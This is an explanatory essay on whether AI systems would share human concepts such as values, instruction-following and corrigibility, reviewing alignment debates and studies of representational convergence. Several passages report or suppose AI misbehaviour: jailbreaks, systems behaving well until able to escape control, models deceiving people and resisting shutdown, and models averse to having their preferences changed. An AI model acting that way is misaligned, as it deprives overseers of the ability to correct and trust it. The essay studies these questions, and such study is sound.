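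Wentworth expects natural abstractions to be roughly discrete, but "follow instructions" seems to be one of several closely related concepts. This is a problem for the idea that instruction-following is a natural abstraction.

Whichever rule a system learns, it also needs to know whose instructions count. Herd asks what a system should do if its principal dies, an impostor gives orders, or members of a group disagree, but he has no good solutions. He also worries about jailbreaking, in which users get around a model's restrictions with carefully written prompts. Training that makes a model more obedient to its principal could make it more obedient to everyone.

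Developers partly deal with this by training models to refuse harmful requests. One commenter thought this would fail as requests became more varied, because nobody could list every harmful action in advance. The system would have to weigh the effects on other people, which requires an understanding of human values and some willingness to act on it. Herd agreed that this requires a good grasp of human values, but expected developers to rank instructions above a model's moral judgement. He also considered the mixture of goals a problem, because a system that remembers its own conclusions may gradually settle how its goals fit together. If training gave it several conflicting goals, it is hard to predict which will dominate.

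### Corrigibility as a single concept

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different answer to these hard cases, which is to train AI systems to be corrigible and give them no other ultimate goal. In his account, a corrigible system treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on giving its principal the power to fix its flaws. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025) applies the proposal to foundation models, the large pretrained models behind current assistants, and presents it as an alternative to loading complex values into them in advance.

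Harms believes that obedience, honesty, caution and willingness to shut down all follow from this one idea. An order to draw cats is an attempt to correct what the system is doing, so ignoring it would take power away from the principal. A corrigible household robot that finds a candle burning in an empty room blows it out, because someone can relight the candle but can't recover the burned wax. It also tells its owner, who may have had a reason for lighting it. When the owner orders a shutdown, the robot complies without arguing, since its reasons for staying on might come from a flaw. Such a system treats a task like fetching coffee only as a means, so it has no reason to protect the task from interruption.

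Harms's system wouldn't necessarily be kind. If its principal asked for a biological weapon, it would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences, and then build one. He thinks misuse is probably the plan's greatest weakness.

Helpfulness doesn't follow from corrigibility either. In one of Harms's examples, Alice has written on her blog that ice cream cheers her up. When she is sad, she sends her AI system out for groceries, and a sale leaves it with spare money. It has good reason to think she would want ice cream. A system that acted on her wishes would buy some, but a corrigible one would not, because she didn't ask for it.

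Yudkowsky has suggested that corrigibility might have a compact core that would be the same whether humans, aliens or another AI were building the corrigible AI. If so, it would be a better candidate for a natural abstraction than human values, which depend on the details of human life. Partly for this reason, Wentworth came to think corrigibility was probably a better target than human values. If corrigibility turns out to be mathematically simple, researchers could more easily check that they had found the right concept inside a model. Even then, a capable system might not tend to become corrigible, since most goals give it reasons to protect itself from change.

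Sceptics suspect that corrigibility is a set of separate requirements. One commenter on Harms's proposal asked why a system that only wanted people to be able to repair it would ever cure cancer. Another wrote that if corrigibility includes obedience, it seems to inherit all the complexity of human preferences. Harms replies that obedience follows from the concept and is not part of its definition. A third critic thought corrigibility was a constraint on goals rather than a goal, because a paperclip-making system and a diamond-making system could both accept every correction and still behave differently when nobody was giving orders. Yudkowsky himself would want separate safeguards, such as a reliable suspend button, with the central principle as a backup.

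One of Harms's own examples makes the bundle view hard to dismiss. A man gets drunk every Friday, which makes him less able to correct his AI system. The system could secretly give him a drug that removes his desire for alcohol, and he would probably approve afterwards. Harms thinks it should offer him the drug openly and accept his refusal, because drugging him in secret might shift power from him to the system. That is surely right, but the simplest reading of "increase his power to correct me" implies that the system should drug him, and ruling this out seems to require a concept of manipulation. Manipulation is hard to define without deciding which of a person's desires are really their own, so relying on it may bring back some of the complexity of human values.

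Harms also tried to express the concept as a formula. Take two sets of values, v and v′, chosen at random, and suppose that v′ is what the principal really values. In the first scenario the principal acts as someone with values v would, and in the second they act on v′. Then

power = average of [v(outcome of the first scenario) − v(outcome of the second scenario)]

The formula counted a person as having power if acting on certain values brings about more of what those values favour. A system that maximized this power was supposed to do whatever the principal's actions indicated. In 2025 Harms reported that a system able to tell whether people's actions match their real values could raise its score by obeying them when the two differ and making the world terrible when they match. People usually do act on their real values, so the formula rewards making the world terrible. Harms withdrew the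 formula, but he still thinks corrigibility is simpler than human values.

One failed formula doesn't show that corrigibility is a complicated concept, since people understood temperature long before they could define it. The failure does weaken the hope of checking a model's concept of corrigibility against a mathematical definition, because no adequate definition exists yet.

Harms originally expected that a nearly corrigible system would help its developers make it fully corrigible. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, persuaded him that this was less likely, because a small improvement in corrigibility might require a completely different kind of mind. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent system behave better on an early attempt.

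Harms has suggested studying whether people who learn about corrigibility come to agree on how a corrigible system should act in new situations. This resembles Wentworth's rough test for natural concepts, and agreement on cases like the secret drug would be some evidence against the bundle view. But such agreement wouldn't show that a language model can easily learn the concept. Harms concedes that people are almost never truly corrigible, so a model trained on human writing might simulate a good person more easily than a corrigible one.

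## The view that a strong AI would share neither concept

Yudkowsky, a colleague of Harms at MIRI, expects a strong AI to lack many of the concepts people would most need it to share. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he described such a system as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth agrees with Yudkowsky about a good deal but is much less sure of disaster. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he looked for a "delta", a small difference in belief that would account for most of their larger disagreements. His best guess was that he accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis and Yudkowsky basically rejects it.

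### If natural abstraction fails

Wentworth works through an extreme case, in which a faithful translation of human concepts would be too long to fit inside the AI system. Developers couldn't give such a system human values. They also couldn't get it to follow instructions reliably, because nothing in the system would match what the words mean. Corrigibility would fail too, unless the concept is natural enough for even a very alien mind to represent, which Wentworth describes as one of Yudkowsky's hopes. A system that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever its own concept of "human" covered, and might replace us with something that fitted the concept and used fewer resources.

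If this view is right, developers could get neither instruction-following nor human values, so it hardly matters whether instruction-following is simpler. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable in such a world. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstraction at about 10–20%.

He calls the extreme case an oversimplification. More realistically, a translation would exist but would be very long, so developers would need great precision to instil it. The learning-theory formula used earlier for instruction-following suggests roughly how hard this would be. With the same error rate and confidence, a concept that took 100 bits to specify could need about 7,200 examples, while a billion-bit concept could need about 69 billion.

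### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was milder than the 2022 list. He expects some agreement on concepts used only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects less agreement on concepts about acting and what one can do with things, and the least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own internal workings.

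Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". People call a proof easy when following it takes little effort, but an AI system might have nothing corresponding to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, or into those it can predict and those it can't. Yudkowsky concedes that this concept may be general enough that an AI would have a matching one anyway. Another participant in the discussion gave "appealing" as a second example, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective. Marriage is a doubtful case. Someone objected that after an annulment a Catholic priest might say a couple had never been married, while other people would say they had, depending on how much weight each gives to religion and law.

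Yudkowsky considers both corrigibility and human values heavily reflective, meaning that they refer to the agent that holds them. Much of what people want for its own sake concerns their own states, such as being happy or free from pain, and most people also want some control over their own future. By contrast, a robot that tries to minimize the amount of blue in the universe has a goal that involves the robot itself only if it is blue. Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI might learn corrigibility by imagining that it is building another AI and could make mistakes, then asking how it would want that AI to behave. A system with very different internal workings might answer differently than we would.

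Responding about a year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI system wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do, but thought it might still need the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict people. He also doubted that corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky reaches the concept through self-examination, but Wentworth thought the behaviour that a fallible builder would want from its creation might be describable without it. That is plausible for shutting down on request, but less so for avoiding manipulation, which depends on how people's minds work, as in Harms's example of the secret drug.

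Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning could reliably aim a system at a goal, even if a reasonably short translation of that goal existed. He guessed that this separate worry accounted for more of the disagreement. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to aim a system reliably either, but he has more hope for techniques such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and pointing it at a chosen concept.

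Several commenters thought Wentworth had misread Yudkowsky. In their view, Yudkowsky expects a smart AI to understand human values well enough and thinks the difficulty is making it care about them. If they are right, Yudkowsky's pessimism depends more on selection than on availability.

### Predicting people

The most direct reply to Yudkowsky builds on the point that representing people's values helps a system predict the human world. People's behaviour and values both depend on their internal workings, and predicting behaviour by treating people as pursuing goals takes little computation. One commenter therefore expected human values to appear in such a system as fairly explicit variables. With less confidence, the commenter expected the same of the values people would hold after more thought, since having some idea of what a young cousin will care about later helps when watching the cousin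 grow up.

Modelling what people say about their values is also useful, even when they don't live up to it, because how they see themselves affects what they do. The commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. Similarly, a system can better predict people's clumsy explanations of their values if it has a clear concept of what they are trying to explain.

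This is a good reply to the claim that an AI system would have no concept of human values, since what we learn about our values by reflection is, for the system, just another fact about people. But its model of those values may still be wrong. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* warns that a model can predict well and still be wrong about quantities it never observes, especially if its assumptions are mistaken. One of its examples is a system that watches an expert driver and infers what the driver values. Suppose the driver always slows down near a school. Either concern for children or fear of a fine could explain this, and the system might never see a situation where the two motives would lead the driver to act differently.

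There may also be no separate set of values to find. Conjecture's *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023) points out that people often resist evidence that threatens their political values. Their values are then affecting their beliefs, whereas the usual picture is that the two are separate and people combine them to make decisions. A commenter on Wentworth's essay compared people to a thermostat. We can describe a thermostat as wanting its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at 20 °C, and on a normal day each description predicts the same behaviour. Another commenter replied that people differ from thermostats because there are facts about which imagined situations would satisfy their goals. That seems true of many goals, though it leaves open how a system should treat people's mistakes and contradictions.

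A sufficiently powerful predictor might not need human concepts. Wentworth's example is an AI that models the world directly as quantum fields, like the earlier simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest. To pass an exam, it could work out which answers the grader would award marks, without considering what the questions mean. One participant asked why this would matter if the system could always predict what a person would accept. Another answered that this approach works only while there is a person to predict. Suppose developers train the system to match a philosopher's moral judgements, and it does so by tracking sound waves in one corner of the philosopher's study. After the philosopher leaves, the system can still act on whatever happens in that corner, but that no longer has anything to do with ethics.

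The example is deliberately extreme, and Wentworth thinks things will probably go better. Critics replied that training on huge amounts of English strongly rewards a model for translating well between its internal concepts and English. For language models, the critics' argument seems stronger.

People who think human values are natural abstractions still have to explain why an AI that has modelled those values would act on them. One commenter noted that their neighbour would be delighted to be given $10,000, but had no way to make the commenter want to give it. Similarly, an adult can understand a four-year-old's theory that the government does bad things because it contains evil people, and correctly predict what the child will say, without using the theory to think about politics. A strong AI might likewise regard human values as part of a picture of the world that it has outgrown.

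If a system does model its principal's values, developers might need to train only a pointer to them, such as the goal "want what this person wants". Harms, who posts as Raelifin, thinks this would be easier than training the system to value joy, autonomy, sacredness and hundreds of other things separately, because the system could work out how to balance them. But he considers such indirect goals fragile and probably lethal in practice.

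### Learning the concept before the motive

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, compare AI training to natural selection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but the people it produced wanted sex and sweet food. Once they had the technology, they used condoms and made ice cream.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith contrasts natural selection with the training of language models. Natural selection could not have made people care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. But a language model learns what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean during pretraining, before developers have done much to shape its motives, so its motives are more likely to involve those concepts.

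Some evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into many separate features. Anthropic and OpenAI have used them to find features that people recognize. One feature in a Claude model responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and is related to others for San Francisco and Alcatraz. The first author on OpenAI's GPT-4 study warned that such features are easy to over-interpret. OpenAI's team found a neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop" but actually responded to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". Its largest autoencoder also missed most of what GPT-4 was doing, capturing only enough to match a model trained with about 10% as much computation.

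Carlsmith also finds it notable that fairly simple post-training has produced assistants that mostly behave well, even in somewhat unfamiliar situations. He complains that pessimists treated the outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the rarity of later outbursts as a sign that it is easier. A critic replied that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic before Sydney and hadn't expected bad cases so early. On their view, a system that cares only about reward would also behave well until it was able to escape control, so good behaviour now is weak evidence. Carlsmith is right that evidence should count in both directions, but its weight depends on whether the systems could have gained anything by misbehaving.

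He accepts that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. He also finds it plausible that current models have quite strange motives. As an example, he quotes an OpenAI model that repeatedly wrote phrases like "they parted illusions" while considering whether to cheat on a task. But in late 2025 he knew of no model that had decided to seek power because its goals were alien to ours. Models had deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for recognizable reasons, such as finishing a task or being helpful.

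The argument from pretraining applies only to systems that start by learning from people. In 2024 Wentworth expected roughly one more change as large as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, before the most powerful systems arrived. A later system that learned mainly by trial and error in simulations might acquire motives before it had any concept of honesty.

### How closely the concepts have to match

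Carlsmith mainly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for more precision than safety requires. They argue that a superintelligent system with slightly wrong values would take over and create a world that is almost worthless to people. Carlsmith accepts this, for the sake of argument, for a system that pursues open-ended, long-term goals as hard as it can, but developers don't have to build one. The usual argument also implies that even a system with perfect values would take over, since that would let it do the most good.

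He would rather have a system that follows instructions and rejects any action that involves seizing power. It would use its concept of following instructions mainly to filter actions, and he thinks filters tolerate more error. He compares this to image classifiers, which can make mistakes that no person would but still correctly label most new photographs of cats. Producing the most cat-like image possible is a harder test of the concept, because it involves searching for whatever scores highest.

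Carlsmith imagines one AI system that refuses to be dishonest and another that refuses to violate "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout training. The second system isn't necessarily dangerous. Two honest people may also disagree about strange hypothetical cases, and we can still trust both of them in an unusual situation. Safety depends on how the system behaves in the dangerous situations it actually faces. If it doesn't follow instructions there, it must at least fail without seeking power.

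If Carlsmith is right, an AI system doesn't have to share the exact human concept of instruction-following, only a concept that is close enough. He adds that nobody has shown that corrigibility is fragile in the way that human values are supposed to be.

The different rules for fetching a coffee are a reason to worry because, although they differ only slightly, they lead to different actions when the speaker orders a shutdown, which is when safety depends on them.

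Carlsmith also discusses what could go wrong if someone asks a system to make as much money as possible over ten years without lying. A capable system may find a harmful plan that doesn't quite count as lying, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. If the rule against lying has too little weight, the system will break it when enough money is at stake. If the rule is absolute, the system may put all its effort into avoiding the slightest chance of a lie and get nothing done. The argument also doesn't help with a system that behaves well during testing to mislead its developers. Carlsmith still finds the prospect of relying on alien motives extremely scary, and hopes that AI systems of intermediate ability will help researchers find an alternative.

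### Many valid moralities

Someone could reject Yudkowsky's view of AI concepts and still doubt that human values are a natural abstraction. In another discussion of the hypothesis, a commenter expected it to hold for most concepts but not morality, because there are infinitely many valid moralities and nothing in the environment picks out a small set of them. A second commenter replied that the hypothesis might still account for the range of possible norms, even if it couldn't determine which to choose.

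This objection is most serious for davidad, who expects independent minds to agree on what is good. It is less serious for Wentworth's argument, which concerns the values people actually have. Two AI systems could agree completely about what people in Lagos and Oslo care about and still have no reason to prefer one city's values. But developers training a system to act on "human values" would still have to choose whose values to use or how to combine them. Instruction-following avoids part of this problem because the principal makes the choice, although a bad principal may make a harmful one.

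A third participant thought that the concepts a system forms depend on what it is trying to do. Most systems that last have to preserve themselves, so they may share concepts useful for survival. This is a reason to expect them to share concepts like danger or damage, but not much reason to expect them to share the concept of mercy.

One commenter on Wentworth's essay expected very powerful AI systems to model the world in similar ways to one another but differently from humans. If so, Wentworth would be right about convergence but wrong that the shared summaries are the concepts of ordinary human thought.

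### The three positions compared

| Link | Human values are natural (Wentworth, davidad) | Instruction-following or corrigibility is simpler (Herd, Harms) | A strong AI would share neither (Yudkowsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability: does the system have a simple representation? | Probably. Wentworth's estimate was about 70%, and davidad thinks the best models already grasp goodness. | Probably, and it should take less to specify than human values do. | Likely for electrons, doubtful for values and corrigibility. |
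| Convergence: do different learners share it? | Wentworth expects this of systems that have to model people, and davidad of independent minds generally. | Uncertain. Corrigibility may have one core, but "follow instructions" has several close variants. | Least likely for reflective concepts, which depend on each system's internal workings. |
| Selection: does training attach behaviour to it? | Wentworth put this at 10–20%. Davidad thinks pretraining makes it fairly easy. | Herd thinks it is feasible, but current training may reward completing the last instruction instead. | Unlikely with current methods, even if the system has the concept. |
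| Robustness: does it hold up under strong optimization? | Wentworth doubts that it would last as systems grow. Davidad expects models' grasp of goodness to improve. | More likely than for values, if people can keep correcting mistakes. | No. Slightly wrong values would lead to disaster. |

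## Do separately trained models form the same concepts, including concepts of value?

Wentworth expects different learners to form many of the same concepts, while Yudkowsky doubts this holds for the concepts people most need an AI system to share. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by comparing the internal activity of separately trained networks. Most comparisons involve ordinary things, such as photographs and their captions, but a few involve harm, moral judgement or a model's own preferences.

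Much of the work responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks of different designs represent data in increasingly similar ways. They found that vision models and language models also became more alike as they grew, although one kind works with images and the other with text. They suggested that this happens because all these models are approaching a single statistical model of reality, and they named the idea after Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

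Something like this should happen if the world has natural abstractions. But the Platonic hypothesis is about how a network arranges everything it represents, while Wentworth's is about particular summaries. Two networks could share the concept of a tree and still arrange most other things differently.

### Two ways to compare networks

A layer of a network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and look at whether the points are arranged similarly. They can't match the numbers directly, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons, and a neuron in one may have no counterpart in the other.

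Neighbour overlap is the simpler measure. For each item, researchers list the k closest items in each network and calculate the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average share over all items.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes account of the whole space. For each network, researchers make a table of how similar every pair of items is, measured relative to the average item. Then

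CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where K_A and K_B are the two tables, ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two tiny networks each place six items along a line:

| | Apple | Pear | Hammer | Saw | Dog | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
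| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Each item has the same closest neighbour in both networks, so neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 100%. But network A puts the tools between the fruit and the animals, while network B puts the fruit in the middle. CKA is only about 0.25. (With a single dimension, it equals the square of the ordinary correlation, which is about 0.5.)

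Neighbour overlap is probably the more relevant measure for Wentworth's purposes. Both networks group apples with pears and hammers with saws, which is nearly enough for them to share the concepts "fruit" and "tool". Distances might matter more for values, because a system that acts on values has to represent how much worse one thing is than another.

Both measures also give positive scores to networks that have nothing in common. For k neighbours among m items, the expected overlap between unrelated networks is k/(m − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. For CKA, the expected score is √(D_A × D_B)/(m − 1), where D_A and D_B are roughly the numbers of independent ways each network's activity varies. On 1,024 items, two unrelated networks score about 0.10 if both numbers are 100 and about 0.39 if both are 400. Larger networks can therefore score higher on CKA without sharing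 anything.

### Does similarity grow with scale?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for chance and found that much of the apparent convergence disappeared. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images and their captions. Following Huh and colleagues, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. This favours deep networks because comparing more layers gives more chances of a high score.

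They then shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole procedure many times to see what scores chance alone would produce. If s is the real score and c is a threshold that the shuffled scores exceed about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero when s is below c. With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17.

Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models were increasingly similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

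But CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways, because it covers the whole space and also depends on distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and counted the links that two networks shared. This covers the whole space but ignores distances. Shared links became more common as models became more capable, even after calibration. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, the trend weakened, and the same happened with neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

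*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the spanning-tree result mostly repeats the one for neighbour overlap, because about 88% of the links that two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

Shi and colleagues also argued that Gröger's calibration can remove a real trend. The chance threshold depends mainly on the layers whose activity varies in the most ways, which need not be the layers where the models are most alike. If chance similarity in those layers grows faster with model size than the uncalibrated score does, the calibrated score falls even though the models are becoming more alike. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the uncalibrated score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89.

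When Shi and colleagues compared layers they had chosen in advance, either the middle or the last, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend in any of the four families. They conclude that whole-space convergence is still an open question. That seems right, though two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few to rule out chance.

They also measured the trends with and without clipping extreme values, a step Huh and colleagues took before comparing networks. In the BLOOMZ family, the middle-layer trends for CKA and neighbour overlap were 0.70 and 0.84 with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. So even the growth of neighbour overlap, which everyone in the dispute accepts, can depend on how researchers prepare the data.

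The amount of agreement is also modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reported that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of items, and took this to mean that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues found the same drop on photographs with captions. With ten neighbours, the typical overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the test becoming harder, because an image's ten closest neighbours are much more alike in the larger set. Chance overlap would be about 0.039 on the smaller set and 0.0006 on the larger one, so the agreement was about twice chance on the first and 14 times chance on the second. Although this is real agreement, the models typically disagreed about more than 90% of an image's nearest neighbours on both sets.

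### Similarity without learning

Language models are much more similar to one another than to vision models, but some of that similarity exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, it also compared untrained networks of the same designs, with random parameters. The untrained networks were more similar to one another than the trained ones were, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 and neighbour overlap of 0.592 against 0.435.

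Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common architecture, and that training makes them less similar. Since an untrained network has no concepts, a CKA of 0.6 between two language models is not in itself evidence that they share any. But the drop in similarity doesn't show that training leaves them with fewer concepts in common. Untrained networks receive the same text and probably represent its superficial features similarly, such as which questions use the same words. Trained networks may be less similar overall but share more meaningful features. Comparisons between images and captions largely avoid the problem of superficial similarity, because a photograph of a dog looks nothing like the word "dog".

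Usama and Chang also split each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models processed the questions similarly at first, then diverged as they worked towards an answer. If the same is true of moral questions, models might represent a dilemma in similar ways but differ in how they work out an answer.

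### Moving a concept from one model to another

A similarity score for a whole space gives little information about any particular concept. A more direct test is to find a concept in one model and check whether it works in another. Language models often encode a concept as a direction, a pattern that researchers can add to a model's activity to push its output towards the concept.

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) gave two language models the same texts and fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's. When the map was used to translate directions for concepts from the first model, the translated directions steered the second model's output. The paper tested eleven concepts and found that different concepts could share the same map. This is better evidence of shared concepts than a high CKA, because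 the translated direction changes what the second model writes.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) provides some similar evidence about harm. It reports that a direction related to refusing harmful requests carries over between languages within a model, though unevenly.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why concepts might transfer even when distances don't match. They suppose that each item has a few attributes (a wolf is an animal, furry and dangerous), and that good models assign an item the same attributes but weight them differently. Items that share many attributes would then be close together in every good model, but the exact distances would depend on the weights. In support, they used sparse autoencoders to extract separate features from vision and language models, and found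 that these features were often more alike across models than the raw activity was.

If moral concepts work in the same way, two models could share the concepts of honesty and kindness and still disagree about white lies. Both could represent a white lie as dishonest and kind, but give these attributes different weights.

It is also hard to know what a shared direction represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) borrows a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. We can't tell which from the pattern of activity, even if a second system has the same pattern. Similarly, a direction that two models use to recognize harm might represent harm to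 people, or it might represent whatever people on the internet call harmful.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system does with the state. This matters because models can share information without using it much, as apparently happened in Usama and Chang's study. A classifier trained on one model's activity predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, slightly better than the 62.9% it would get by always guessing the more common outcome. But removing this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on how the researchers chose the questions.

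### The same concepts, different preferences

Two models can share a concept of value without sharing preferences. They can recognize cruelty or loyalty in the same situations and still rank outcomes differently, just as a person can know what someone else values without wanting the same things. Evidence about a model's choices is evidence about its preferences, and only indirectly about its concepts.

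*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports cases in which a model reversed its moral judgement of a story when it reasoned in a different language. Poor translation is unlikely to be the cause. Ratings of the stories' moral dimensions correlated at above 0.8 across languages, which suggests that the translations kept most of the moral content, and the reasoning language had a far larger effect than any translation bias. So a single model can apparently recognize much the same moral features in a story and still reach opposite conclusions. This supports Alfour's complaint that models give contradictory moral answers.

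Differences between models can persist through a good deal of training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training in place of human raters. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Some of the ten were built on Google's Gemma models and others on Meta's Llama models.

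They asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In an earlier study using this method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same data. The new study used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement and freedom) or communion (relationships with others). Llama-based models ranked agency words relatively higher, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words relatively higher. The top ten answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

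The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained models, before any training on human preferences. They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human choices, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 choices, and even then reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, still differed from both. Another team had used a training method that preserves more of the original language model, and its reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 choices.

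Llama and Gemma presumably both represent love and freedom well enough to use the words sensibly, but they differ in which one they rank higher. This is a problem for the selection step as well as for convergence, because training two assistants on the same human choices may reinforce somewhat different values. The effect is moderate, though, and one-word answers are a crude test of what a model would do when freedom and love conflict.

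### Do preferences converge as models grow?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that language models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome each model preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question several times and switched the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

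They then fitted a utility, a number for how much a model values an outcome, to each model's choices. Their method treats the utility of an outcome x as uncertain, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

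Larger models fitted this description better. They were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and in the largest models such cycles occurred in less than 1% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the 500 utilities between models and found that they were substantially more similar among models that scored higher on a general knowledge test.

Part of this rise may come from better measurement. If a small model often chooses inconsistently, estimates of its preferences will be noisy, and noise lowers the correlation between two models' measured utilities. Suppose two models have identical preferences, but random error contributes as much variance to their measured utilities as the preferences do. The correlation will be only 0.5. If the error variance falls to a ninth of that amount, the correlation rises to 0.9, although the preferences have not changed. On this explanation,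 larger models do share preferences, but smaller ones may share them too.

People would not always endorse the preferences the models shared. OpenAI's GPT-4o would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to outcomes in which their preferences would later change. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that current models resist retraining. But if it holds for more capable models, scale alone won't make models corrigible. Models could therefore converge with one another without converging on human values.

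Christian's team found an apparently opposite trend. They compared Llama and Gemma models of different sizes on the one-word question, and the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" grew with size in almost every comparison. The score they used for each word was

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p and q are the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama models give to the word. This score can grow simply because larger models concentrate on fewer answers. Suppose a small Gemma model gives "Freedom" a probability of 5% and a small Llama model gives it 10%. The score is about 0.05. If larger models give it 20% and 40%, the score is about 0.21, although Llama is still exactly twice as likely as Gemma to choose the word. The growth in the gap may therefore be partly an effect of confidence.

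The two studies can also both be right. Most of the variation in Mazeika's list may come from comparisons that are easy for anyone who knows what people like, such as a pleasant gift against a disaster. Models could increasingly agree on these while still disagreeing about how to rank two good things. The hard cases in getting an AI system to act on human values are mostly choices between good things.

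### Learning from the same text

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about many different learners, but language models are fairly similar to one another. They mostly use the same basic design, and their training data overlap a great deal. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data explain why preferences converge. The models they tested may also have had similar post-training, which would have the same effect.

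In the earlier example of the biased coin, the two observers' agreement was evidence about the coin because they saw different tosses. If both had counted the same 500 tosses, their estimates would have matched exactly, including any error due to chance. Two language models trained on the same websites are closer to this second case.

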